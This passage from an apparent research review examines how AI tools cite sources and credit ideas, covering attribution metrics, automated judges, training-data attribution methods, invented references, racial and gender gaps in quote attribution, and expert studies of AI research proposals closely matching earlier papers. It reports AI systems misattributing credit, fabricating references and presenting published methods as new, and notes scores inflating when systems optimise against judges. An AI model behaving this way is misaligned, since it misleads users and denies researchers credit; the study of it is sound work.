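| C | Statement 2 | Yes | Yes |
| D | Statement 3 | Yes | Yes |
| E (tutorial) | Statement 4 | Yes | No |
| F | Statement 5 | No | No |
| G (2023 paper) | Not cited | – | Yes |
| H | Not cited | – | No |

Four of the five statements have full support, so recall is 4/5 = 0.80. Five of the six citations count, so precision is 5/6 = 0.83. The tool looks fairly trustworthy.

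The evaluator then removes the documents one at a time, with enough reruns to rule out chance. Only removing A, C or D changes the statements that cite it, so half of the six citations point to a source that made a difference. Removing the tutorial changes nothing, but without the 2023 paper the tool no longer recommends clustering, so the user would credit the tutorial for an idea that the tool took from Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Audits of deployed systems can count the pages that a tool read but didn't cite, but that count alone would not distinguish G from H.

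The citations to B and E are still useful for checking the claims, and a careful human author might include them for that reason.

### Missed credit and false attribution

Zhou and colleagues define two error rates for self-attribution, a model's statement about what shaped its answer. The same rates apply to citations if we treat each citation as a claim that the source influenced the answer.

missed-credit rate = influential sources without credit ÷ all influential sources

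false-attribution rate = non-influential sources with credit ÷ all non-influential sources

In the example, A, C, D and G were influential, and the tool credited all of them except G, so the missed-credit rate is 25 percent. B, E, F and H were not influential, and the tool cited three of them, so the false-attribution rate is 75 percent. Balanced accuracy, one minus the average of the two rates, is 0.50. A tool that decided what to cite by tossing a coin would get the same score on average.

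A tool can avoid missing any credit by citing everything it reads, or avoid false attributions by citing nothing, so neither rate alone shows whether a tool attributes ideas faithfully. Either strategy gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

Real models come close to these extremes. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models 1,708 trivia and common-misconception questions, each with a right or wrong answer suggested by a user. The models had to end by naming any information their answer depended on. Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never made a false attribution, but it credited the suggestion in only 1 percent of the cases where the suggestion had decided the answer. GPT-5 mini had the lowest missed-credit rate, 29 percent, but it also credited the suggestion in 65 percent of the cases where the suggestion made no difference. Their balanced accuracies were 0.50 and 0.53. The best model, GPT-5.5,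 reached 0.66.

Ordinary accuracy would hide failures to credit suggestions, because suggestions seldom change a strong model's answer. For Claude Opus 5.5, suggestions influenced 126 of roughly 3,400 responses, so a model that never credited anyone would be right about 96 percent of the time.

Balanced accuracy can also mislead when a tool reads many documents. If the tool in the example had retrieved twelve more documents and used none of them, its false-attribution rate would fall from 75 to 19 percent and its balanced accuracy would rise to 0.78, even though the user would see the same answer with the same citations. It would help to also report the share of citations that go to influential sources, which would stay at 50 percent.

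A model can also get a low score without misleading anyone. If the user suggests the clustering method and the model would have recommended it anyway, crediting her counts as a false attribution. That is fair if the model writes "I got this from you" but harsh if it only writes "as you suggested".

### How far to trust automated judges

People rarely do this checking now, so the scores depend on how well automated judges agree with people. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Gao and colleagues' judge reached 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision in 2023. Newer judges are general-purpose language models and do better. The one in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scored between 0.79 and 0.88 against the majority view of three people, depending on the kind of citation failure.

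People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators labelled 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations. The automated judge's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.86 for one and 0.81 for the other, compared with 0.85 between the two annotators. On this evidence, the judge is about as good as another annotator.

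But the judge erred only by being too strict, in six disagreements with one person and eight with the other. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.2, which flagged 12 claims that a human annotator accepted.

If a judge is consistently strict, its mistakes add up. People sometimes defend imperfect judges on the ground that their mistakes cancel out, as *LLMpedia* (2026) does for a judge of encyclopedia claims. But in the paper's own check, the judge had given each of three verdicts to 33 claims, and human review changed those counts to 37, 24 and 38. Comparisons between systems are probably safer than absolute scores, as long as the judge is equally strict with all of them.

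The way researchers check a judge can also make it look more accurate than it is. The reviewers for *LLMpedia* saw each verdict and said whether they agreed, which may have made them more likely to agree. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) used a better design, in which people labelled some citations from scratch and edited GPT-4o's labels for others.

Automatic judges become less reliable once a system optimises for their scores. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the judge scored highest for recall. On one set of questions, the judge put recall at 83.9 percent, while people put it at 79.3. Without this selection, the two scores were within a point of each other.

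### What the scores leave out

None of these measures tests whether credit reaches the person who had the idea first. If the research tool had found only the tutorial, citing it would be faithful by every test above, because the tutorial supports the claim and influenced the answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun would still get no credit. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of sources to other measures. A human scholar would be expected to follow the tutorial's references back to the paper. A benchmark could test for that, but its designers would first have to establish who originated each idea. Experts can sometimes do this, one case at a time, by comparing an answer with a particular earlier paper.

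Support scores also give no credit for honest uncertainty. If a model writes "I don't know where this method comes from, so search before calling it new," ALCE scores the sentence zero for recall because it has no citation. Adding a weakly related citation would not lower that score, and might raise it if the judge is lenient. A developer who trained a model only to raise this score would teach it to avoid the most honest answer when it can't identify a source.

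Tests of influence have a different limitation, because they can remove only the information in the prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a model that answers from memory is right to report that it relied on "none" of the information it was given. But if it learned the clustering method from the 2023 paper during training, the idea still came from Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Researchers have to look for that connection in the training data.

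## Can an idea be traced to the documents a model learned it from?

Asking a model where it learned an idea doesn't work for most ideas, because ordinary training doesn't link what the model learns to the document it came from.

Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, separated only by markers. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, observe that this standard practice neglects attribution. The documents carry no identifiers, though developers could add them. Suppose the 2023 clustering paper was in the training data. The names Lin, Trivedi and Sun would have appeared at the top, and the account of the method some pages later. A model could learn to predict that account well without connecting it to the names. Mossel writes that the model generally can't recover the link afterwards.

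A model can still learn who said something, as it learns other facts, if the attribution appears in enough documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante Alighieri and Florence. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and a model trained without some of them did worse on the related questions. Famous quotations work the same way, because many pages print them next to a name. If most of those pages named the wrong person, the model would probably learn the wrong name.

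Heavily cited papers are another partial exception. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. Their error rate is the number of invented and missing names divided by the number of different names in the true and generated lists combined. If a model credited the clustering paper to Lin, Trivedi and a stranger, one of the four different names would be invented and one missing, an error rate of 50 percent. Error rates were above 98 percent for rarely cited papers and below 37 percent for highly cited ones. Most papers are closer to the rarely cited group, since the median paper in the collection of 1.92 million from which the sample came had seven citations.

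These models' training data is secret, so Zhong and colleagues used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in it. They checked that highly cited papers also appear more often in Google results and in two open collections of training text. Their models had the paper's title to work from, but a user who wants to know who invented a method often has only a description of it, which probably makes the inventor harder to identify.

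A model that fails to name a paper's authors may still have learned them. Zhong and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of the task and concluded that most failures on obscure papers are failures to retrieve names that the model has some trace of. They also found that before an open model starts to answer, its internal states reflect how prominent the paper is. This signal might help models write "I don't know where this comes from" at the right moments, although a paper's prominence doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

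### Whose words go uncredited

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models credit quotations to their authors and whether this depends on the author's race or gender. Models recognise famous authors more often, so the researchers matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names, to avoid confusing the effects of fame with those of race and gender. Their benchmark, AttriBench, has two sets of quotations. One has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The other has 7,656 quotations from 3,324 people, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and white authors.

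They gave the quotations to 11 models without a search tool and asked for the author either directly or indirectly. The indirect request was for a one-sentence summary of the quotation's context, which a model could write with or without naming anyone. Even with the direct request, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, two of the strongest models in the test, were right only about 25 to 27 percent of the time on the first set of quotations and 21 to 23 percent on the second.

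A model may be able to name a source but omit it unless asked. With the indirect request, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the first set fell from 26.7 to 13.0 percent. In one example, it could attribute a quotation to Alice Walker when asked, but left her out when summarising the context.

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet identified white men about 10 percentage points more often than any other group in the first set, and Black women least often. The omissions follow a similar pattern. In the table, "name not supplied" is the percentage of indirect requests for which the model named nobody. "Name supplied" is the percentage for which it failed to name the right author even though the prompt included both the quotation and its author's name.

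| Model and condition | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, name not supplied | 47.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.1, name supplied | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, name not supplied | 29.1 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, name supplied | 15.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 |

Berman and colleagues call both kinds of omission "suppression". The word seems too strong for the first kind, because a model that doesn't recognise a quotation has no name to suppress. Supplying the name rules out that explanation, and it nearly closes the gap for GPT-5.1 in this set, but a large gap remains for Llama-4 Maverick. GPT-5.1 also did worse on the second set, where it failed to name 12 percent of Asian authors and 4 percent of white authors, though the sample was smaller. I think this is mostly a difference in what models can recall, plus some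 difference in whom they mention when they have the name.

It is unclear why models correctly credit equally famous authors at such different rates. For a subset of the quotations, Berman and colleagues counted web pages that contain both the full quotation and the author's name. The four groups had similar averages, so unequal exposure online is an unlikely explanation. Models may guess when they don't recognise a quotation, and if they guess white men more often, they will correctly credit more white men by chance.

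### Invented references

When a user asks for references, a model working from memory may produce ones that don't exist. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

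GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals, while its accuracy on years barely depended on citations. So a partly remembered reference to the clustering paper might credit Lin but not Trivedi and Sun. Niimi estimates that references start to become reliable at around 90 citations and are nearly perfect from 1,248, but these thresholds are rough because they come from only 100 references. GPT-4.1 also merged famous works. For example, it credited Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which combines their real paper's title with wording from a survey.

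In a much larger audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. The share without a good match ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 did better, at 48.8 percent. Every model invented more references when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work, by an average of 19 percentage points. These rates are probably a little high, since a second check of 75 references counted as invented found that 8 were real. *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates from 14 to 95 percent across 13 models, and no consistent effect from online search.

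When Naser put the same questions to the models without asking for references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. This matters at least as much for credit as the invented references do, because a user who doesn't ask for sources will usually get none.

A user who asks for references can check them by comparing several models' answers. When three or more models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6 percent of the time. But this check favours highly cited papers. The median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, compared with seven for the papers in Zhong and colleagues' collection.

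### Calculating a document's influence

Training data attribution methods estimate which training documents influenced a model's output. Pang and colleagues distinguish methods that put markers in the data before training from methods that infer a source afterwards. Markers can give firmer answers, but the developer has to add them in advance. Inferring the source works on existing models but gives only probabilistic results.

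The most direct approach would be to apply the leave-one-out test to training documents, training the model again without each one. Doing this for billions of documents is impossible in practice. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

Here z is a training document, z′ is the answer being traced, and θ\* is the model's weights after training. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the gradients change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. The superscript T means we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

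The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the gradient for the document, which shows how the weights would have to move to predict it better.
2. Multiply by the inverse of H, which adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists each movement.
3. Find the gradient for the answer and see how well it lines up with the result.

A large positive score means giving the document less weight in training would make the answer less likely, while a score near zero means doing so would make little difference.

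Most of the computation comes from H, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, and the formula uses the inverse of the whole table. It also requires a separate gradient for each training document. To reduce the computation, researchers approximate H or, in the crudest version, leave it out.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions don't approximate leave-one-out retraining. They come closer to estimating the effect of nudging the trained model away from one document while keeping its other predictions much the same. Like the leave-one-out test, they can give low scores to documents that repeat one another.

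Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores against a known answer. They chose facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland and removed from the training text every sentence they could find that mentioned both the city and the country. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. They trained one model on the full text and another on what remained. For facts that only the first model had learned, a good method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

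The method usually didn't give its highest scores to sentences that mentioned both names in a fact. Of the ten top-scoring sentences for each fact, at most 35 percent on average mentioned both names in one collection of text, and at most 26 percent in Wikipedia. With one leading approximation, 66 percent of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method did better on one grammatical pattern, which appeared in up to 86 percent of the top sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair payments or misplaced blame.

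Their experiment also suggests that some facts have no single source. The model trained on the full Wikipedia data had learned roughly 660 of the facts in the test, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of these right. It may have used indirect clues, the filter may have missed some sentences, and a few answers may have been lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice. The models were also small. The largest training set had 5.6 billion word fragments, while a modern model learns from trillions.

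### Searching for the same words

At that larger scale, searching for shared wording takes much less computation than calculating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has made public. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion word fragments, in about 4.5 seconds per response.

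The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the data and keeps those with the least common wording. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by their overlap with the whole conversation.

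Sometimes the result is informative. When OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the training data. That line works out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. In another example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien with the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the line in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The writer of the fan fiction may well have borrowed it too.

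Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't treat the retrieved documents as causes of a response or as citations for it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the tool can also highlight a passage that never appears as a whole in the data, because it merges overlapping matches.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) searched for pieces of code after changing the names in them. In longer pieces, each new name interrupted the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first in the results.

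Shared wording may also appear mostly in the parts of an answer that matter less. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by an OLMo model and found little copied text. Of the copied fragments, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 percent were in the decision.

### Ranking documents by what they support

A search tool can instead compare meanings. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) set up a test in which they knew the source documents. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and ideas, then trained nine open models further on this text. They then asked these nine models short questions about the articles. For each answer, an attribution method had to rank the articles that might support it.

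The test makes it hard to find the right documents by matching topic or wording alone. Some documents restate an article's facts in new words, and these count as correct. Others, which Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier call anti-documents, keep the topic and much of the wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. The researchers also disguised the questions in four ways, such as surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking them indirectly.

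They measured how often a correct document appeared among the top ten results. The strongest existing search method for each case scored 37.3 percent on average. Their own ranking model, which they trained to reject anti-documents, scored 52.2 percent. It did best on plain questions, at 77.2 percent, but scored only 17.7 percent on indirect ones. Matching by word overlap almost never succeeded, finding a correct document for about one answer in a thousand on the two largest models.

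These are good results for a hard task, but the method had only a few thousand articles and their variants to search, and a correct document was always among them. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn that a high rank is evidence of support within the collection, not a definitive claim about cause. The scoring is also a problem for credit, because a restatement counts as a correct answer, so a method can score well without distinguishing the original article from a rewritten version.

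### A proof in two wordings

Consider a standard proof that among any six people, three all know one another or three are all strangers. A textbook might say:

> Colour each edge of a complete graph on six vertices red or blue. Any vertex has three edges of the same colour, say red. If a red edge joins two of their far ends, it completes a red triangle. Otherwise the far ends form a blue triangle.

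A model might write:

> Each guest at a party of six either knows at least three of the others or has never met at least three of them. If a guest knows three others, either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with the guest, or all three are strangers to one another.

The argument is the same, with people as vertices and colours showing who knows whom. But the two passages never share more than two words in a row, so an exact-match search won't connect them.

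A search by meaning could find the textbook, along with lecture notes, an encyclopedia article and several forum answers. It would rank them by how closely they resemble the model's answer, so the top result might be a forum post about a party even if the model had learned the proof from the textbook. The model might also have learned from all of them, or worked out the steps from its experience with similar puzzles. To find out which, someone would have to remove the documents, one at a time and in groups, and retrain the model each time. If no single removal made a difference, it would be wrong to insist that one of the documents must be the source.

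Nobody expects a citation for this proof, but the source matters more for a lemma from one recent paper that also appears in the author's lecture notes and in a survey. A model doesn't need to know which copy it learned from to give credit, because all three lead back to the same person. Giving credit is harder when two people proved the lemma independently. A careful human author who knew of both proofs would cite both, and a model could do the same without claiming to have learned from either.

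### What an outsider can check

| Question | Open training data | Closed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer copy a passage? | Search the full data | Search the public web, which may differ from the data |
| Was a particular paper in the data? | Search for the paper | Usually only the developer can look |
| Did that paper influence the answer? | Estimate influence, or retrain a small model without it | Only the developer can run a full test |
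| Did someone publish the idea earlier? | Search the literature | Search the literature |

Open data is most useful for ruling sources out. If the clustering paper and every description of its method were missing from OLMo's training data, and OLMo still proposed the method without searching, it would have had to put the idea together itself. Outsiders can check the data for such descriptions, but it would be hard to show that none are there, because they may use different vocabulary.

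When the training data is closed, an outsider can search public collections like those Zhong and colleagues used. A match shows that a developer could have obtained the text. If a publication is dated after the training data ends, the model can't have learned the idea from that publication. The outsider can also ask the model for a source in several new conversations and check whether the papers it names exist and contain the idea. None of this would show that the model took the method from Lin, Trivedi and Sun, but the chatbot owner needs only a literature search to credit them. If the possible source is someone's unpublished manuscript, a literature search won't find it.

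## How often do models present published work as new?

The earliest evidence comes from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Lee and colleagues chose it because a public reconstruction of its training data exists, so they could search for the sources of its output. *Beyond memorization*, Penn State's own account of the work, reports that they tested 210,000 generated texts and that GPT-2's training data contained 8 million documents. For each text, a search engine picked out the ten most similar documents, and a detector then looked for matching passages.

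GPT-2 occasionally copied or paraphrased text and reused ideas. In one set of 30,000 texts, 0.5 to 0.7 percent contained a copied passage, depending on how the model selected its words, and at most 0.4 percent contained a borrowed idea. Larger versions generally plagiarised more. The rates also rose when Lee and colleagues trained a small version further on articles about COVID-19. Up to 5.5 percent of its texts then paraphrased one of those articles, and up to 4.9 percent reused an idea from one. A version trained further on scientific abstracts almost never plagiarised them. The COVID-19 articles were much more alike than the abstracts, and removing the most similar articles mostly lowered the rates.

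Lee and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the detector misses most borrowed ideas. But it also raised false alarms. In a manual check, only 62 percent of the passages it flagged as borrowed ideas really were. A bigger problem for studying credit is that the researchers didn't ask GPT-2 for anything new, which they would have to do to measure how often it presents old work as new. GPT-2 started from an empty prompt and wrote text that resembled web pages, including a newsletter sign-up form that appeared nearly 10,000 times in its training data and that nobody would mistake for a new idea.

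### Fifty AI-written research documents

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI systems. They generated 36 of these with a program from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the study that produced the "resonance graph". The program uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write detailed proposals on a given topic. For each of 12 topics in language processing, an expert in that topic received five proposals and chose three to score. The other 14 documents were examples that developers had published to demonstrate their systems: four proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

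The experts used a five-point scale. The last column counts the documents for which authors of the supposed source replied to Gupta and Pruthi.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Source authors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers part by part | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
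| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. When an expert gave either score, they emailed the source's authors and adjusted the score based on the reply. This left 12 confirmed cases out of 50, or 24 percent. The share rises to 36 percent with the six cases in which they couldn't reach the authors.

The source authors did not agree with every accusation. They replied about 18 documents, six of which ended up with a score of 3 or lower. If the authors who never replied had agreed at the same rate, the total would be about 32 percent.

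Five of the 14 showcase examples (36 percent) were confirmed cases, compared with seven of the 36 fresh proposals (19 percent). The numbers are small, but developers presumably published the showcase examples because they thought they were good, and evidently hadn't noticed the overlap with earlier work.

### DualDiff and its source

One of The AI Scientist's papers proposed "DualDiff", a change to diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise step by step. DualDiff uses learned weights to combine the outputs of two models, one for lower-resolution and one for higher-resolution data. An expert matched it to "Switch Diffusion Transformer", a 2024 paper by Byeongjun Park and colleagues that combines several paths through a diffusion model.

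Gupta and Pruthi describe the gating mechanism, which controls how the paths are combined, as identical in the two papers. DualDiff also adds a "diversity loss", a training penalty based on the distances between pairs of outputs. Park and colleagues had a very similar penalty, also based on pairwise distances, which they called a "diffusion prior loss". They confirmed the top score of 5.

The match looks a little looser than the one between the "resonance graph" and the clustering paper. One component is analogous rather than identical, and the idea of training at several resolutions together had appeared in a different paper in 2023. A human author who knew both papers could perhaps have written an honest article about combining them. But The AI Scientist did not cite Park and colleagues, even after 20 rounds of searching for work to cite.

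### Why the novelty check removed so few proposals

Si and colleagues' program already includes a check for copied ideas, and it is the last step before a proposal comes out:

1. A model writes search queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, until it has 100 papers or has searched ten times.
2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten separately.
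4. If any paper is substantially similar, the program discards the proposal.

This check removed only about 1 percent of proposals. To see where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi tried two models on the full set of 480 papers that GPT-4o had disguised. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused to write the disguises.) The table gives the percentage of copies that each model caught:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
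|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| The proposal and a search engine | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| The proposal alone | 1.3 | 32.7 |

GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the disguises. Both models did far worse when they had to find the source themselves, so Gupta and Pruthi conclude that the main difficulty is retrieval. The commercial and academic tools also struggled to find the sources in real cases. On the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar listed the source once and Turnitin never did.

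Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, though. If the check had caught half of all copies, as Claude did in this test, and 19 percent of the surviving proposals were still copies, it would have removed about one proposal in six. It removed one in a hundred, so it must be much worse at catching the copies that the program produces than at catching deliberate ones. One likely reason is that it compares papers one at a time, and a proposal that mixes three papers may not be substantially similar to any of them. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) gives examples in which the check passed an idea even though several of the papers it retrieved had a similar purpose.

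The test also consisted entirely of copies, so a detector that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100 percent. With the older model as the judge, the check had passed almost everything. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, ran the same check with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They disguised 95 published papers in four ways each and planted the source in a list of up to 20 papers for the check to search. It rejected all 380 copies. But when they removed the sources from the lists, it still rejected 359 of the copies. It also rejected 96 percent of a separate set of ideas that researchers had gone on to publish at least in part.

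A better check, from a system called CoI-Agent, caught 368 of the 380 copies and rejected 3.8 percent of the later-published ideas. Liu, Zhao and colleagues' own method, which breaks a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier claims, caught 367 and rejected 1.5 percent. So current models can recognise a disguised copy while rejecting few other ideas, if they are given a short list that includes the source.

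Finding the source in a large collection has also become easier. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models merged two to four papers into one and entrants searched 100,000 articles for the originals. The best system searched for each sentence separately, which helped it isolate traces of a particular source. It placed 85 percent of the sources in its top ten results, compared with 58 percent for an ordinary word-matching search. These results don't contradict the failures of Turnitin and OpenScholar, because every source was in the collection and the organisers had favoured merged papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources.

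### Reviewers with a different task

Si and colleagues had got a much more favourable result from the same program. They recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas without knowing which came from people. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same format to hide differences in style. Across 298 reviews, the AI ideas scored higher for novelty than the human ones, by more than chance would explain, and perhaps slightly lower for feasibility.

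The two groups of experts had different instructions. Si and colleagues asked reviewers to rate novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and paid them $25 per review. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to be suspicious and to think, "Let me find the original paper to prove this point." They also shared their hypothesis that the proposals contained significant plagiarism and asked the experts to concentrate on strong cases.

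An instruction like this makes people search harder. A reviewer who is only rating an idea compares it with the papers she remembers, so she is less likely to recognise an old method described in unfamiliar vocabulary, whereas an expert looking for a source will translate the vocabulary and search again. The instruction also changes how readily people call a resemblance plagiarism, which is presumably why the source authors lowered some of the scores.

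Both results could therefore be right. A disguised copy that nobody recognises gets the same novelty score as a new idea, so a set of AI proposals could be one-quarter copies and still beat the human average. Human researchers might even be at a disadvantage, because they tend to use their field's usual terms, which remind reviewers of related work. (The restyling may have reduced this effect, but it was meant to leave the content alone.)

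First impressions of a proposal can also mislead about its quality. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) followed the ideas through to completed projects and reports large gaps between how the AI ideas looked on paper and how they turned out. Its results don't show where the ideas came from.

### How far to trust the 24 percent

Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher, because checking for plagiarism is laborious and their experts had limited time. That is a good reason to think the experts missed some sources, but other features of the study could have inflated the measured rate.

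The experts were asked to find plagiarism, and they chose which three of five proposals to score. An expert who recognised a source in one proposal would naturally choose that one. At the extreme, if none of the 24 unscored proposals was a copy, the confirmed rate for fresh proposals would fall from 19 percent to 12 percent (seven out of 60). Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that the choice may have biased the sample, but they had a sensible reason for offering it, since even an expert doesn't know every part of her topic.

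Priming is less of a worry for the confirmed cases, because the source's authors also had to agree. They may like to see their work as influential, so they aren't neutral judges, but they could compare the methods in more detail than anyone else. Gupta and Pruthi also published the scores and explanations so that others could check them.

The sample has just 50 documents, and even if it were random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 14 to 37 percent. The documents came from only two systems, and all the fresh proposals were about language models and related technology. Researchers in that field publish a great many papers on similar methods, so overlap may be more common there than in a field like botany.

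The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same suspicious experts a set of proposals written by people. If the experts had judged 20 percent of those to be copies too, the finding would be about research proposals in general, not about AI.

The word "plagiarised" is also open to question, because the study shows that ideas matched earlier papers, not that the model took them from those papers. The experts considered only papers from before Claude's training cutoff, so the model could have learned from them in training. But Si and colleagues' program also puts the titles and abstracts of ten retrieved papers in the prompt when it asks for ideas, so the model could have drawn on a source there instead, or not used the matching paper at all.

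So 24 percent is a believable figure for the share of documents whose methods closely matched earlier work. It isn't a rate for AI-generated ideas in general, and especially not for everyday answers, where nobody has asked for an original method.

### Text that someone could rebuild from the web

Automatic measures don't need experts, who may be busy or suspicious. The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024 in "AI as Humanity's Salieri", measures how much of a text someone could reconstruct from pieces of text already on the web. The less they could reconstruct, the more original the text's language. Gupta and Pruthi cite this work as finding that language models' output contains substantial word-for-word matches with web text, even though readers struggle to tell machine-written poems from human ones.

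The index measures wording rather than ideas, as a plagiarism checker does, so a new theorem stated in stock mathematical phrases would look unoriginal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues showed that a copy can share few phrases with its source. They allowed at most 2 percent of the six-word sequences in a disguised proposal to appear in its source, and a second check confirmed that the most heavily disguised proposals still made the same contribution.

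It is easier to measure how often AI ideas repeat each other than how much they draw on any particular paper. Si and colleagues' program generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, and only about 5 percent remained after it removed near-duplicates. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of the finished proposals were still less varied than those of human papers on the same topics. If a recurring idea matches somebody's paper, many users could receive it without the author's name.

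### Human papers and newer models

The nearest thing to a human base rate comes from *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1,136 human papers from 2026 about automated research and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write the same number of proposals under each of four conditions. A language model then compared each document with its five closest matches in the literature up to 2025. It found an earlier match for the proposed approach in 3.4 percent of the human papers and 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the AI proposals. The human papers were also more likely to address a problem that an earlier paper had stated (19 percent, compared with 8 to 13 percent).

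Zhong, Xu and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI proposals are more original than the human papers, even though the analysis found far less overlap with earlier methods in the AI proposals. Some of the human papers continue the same group's earlier work, which is normal and usually involves citing it. The low figure for AI may also partly reflect the method. An automatic search selected the five matches by comparing titles and abstracts, so it might have missed a source that used different vocabulary. The analysis shows that some overlap is normal in human research, so it would be wrong to expect zero overlap from AI.

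In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) had six experts rate five proposals from newer models, each produced by a different way of organising a model's work. Average novelty ranged from 2.17 out of 5 for a model that criticised and revised its own draft to 4.17 for two other methods, one of them built on Gemini 3 Pro. A method using GPT-5.1 scored 3.83. These ratings don't support Saraogi and colleagues' claim that the more elaborate methods plagiarise less. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check for plagiarism, and experts can miss it, as those who rated the "resonance graph" did. One proposal per method is also far too few to rank the methods.

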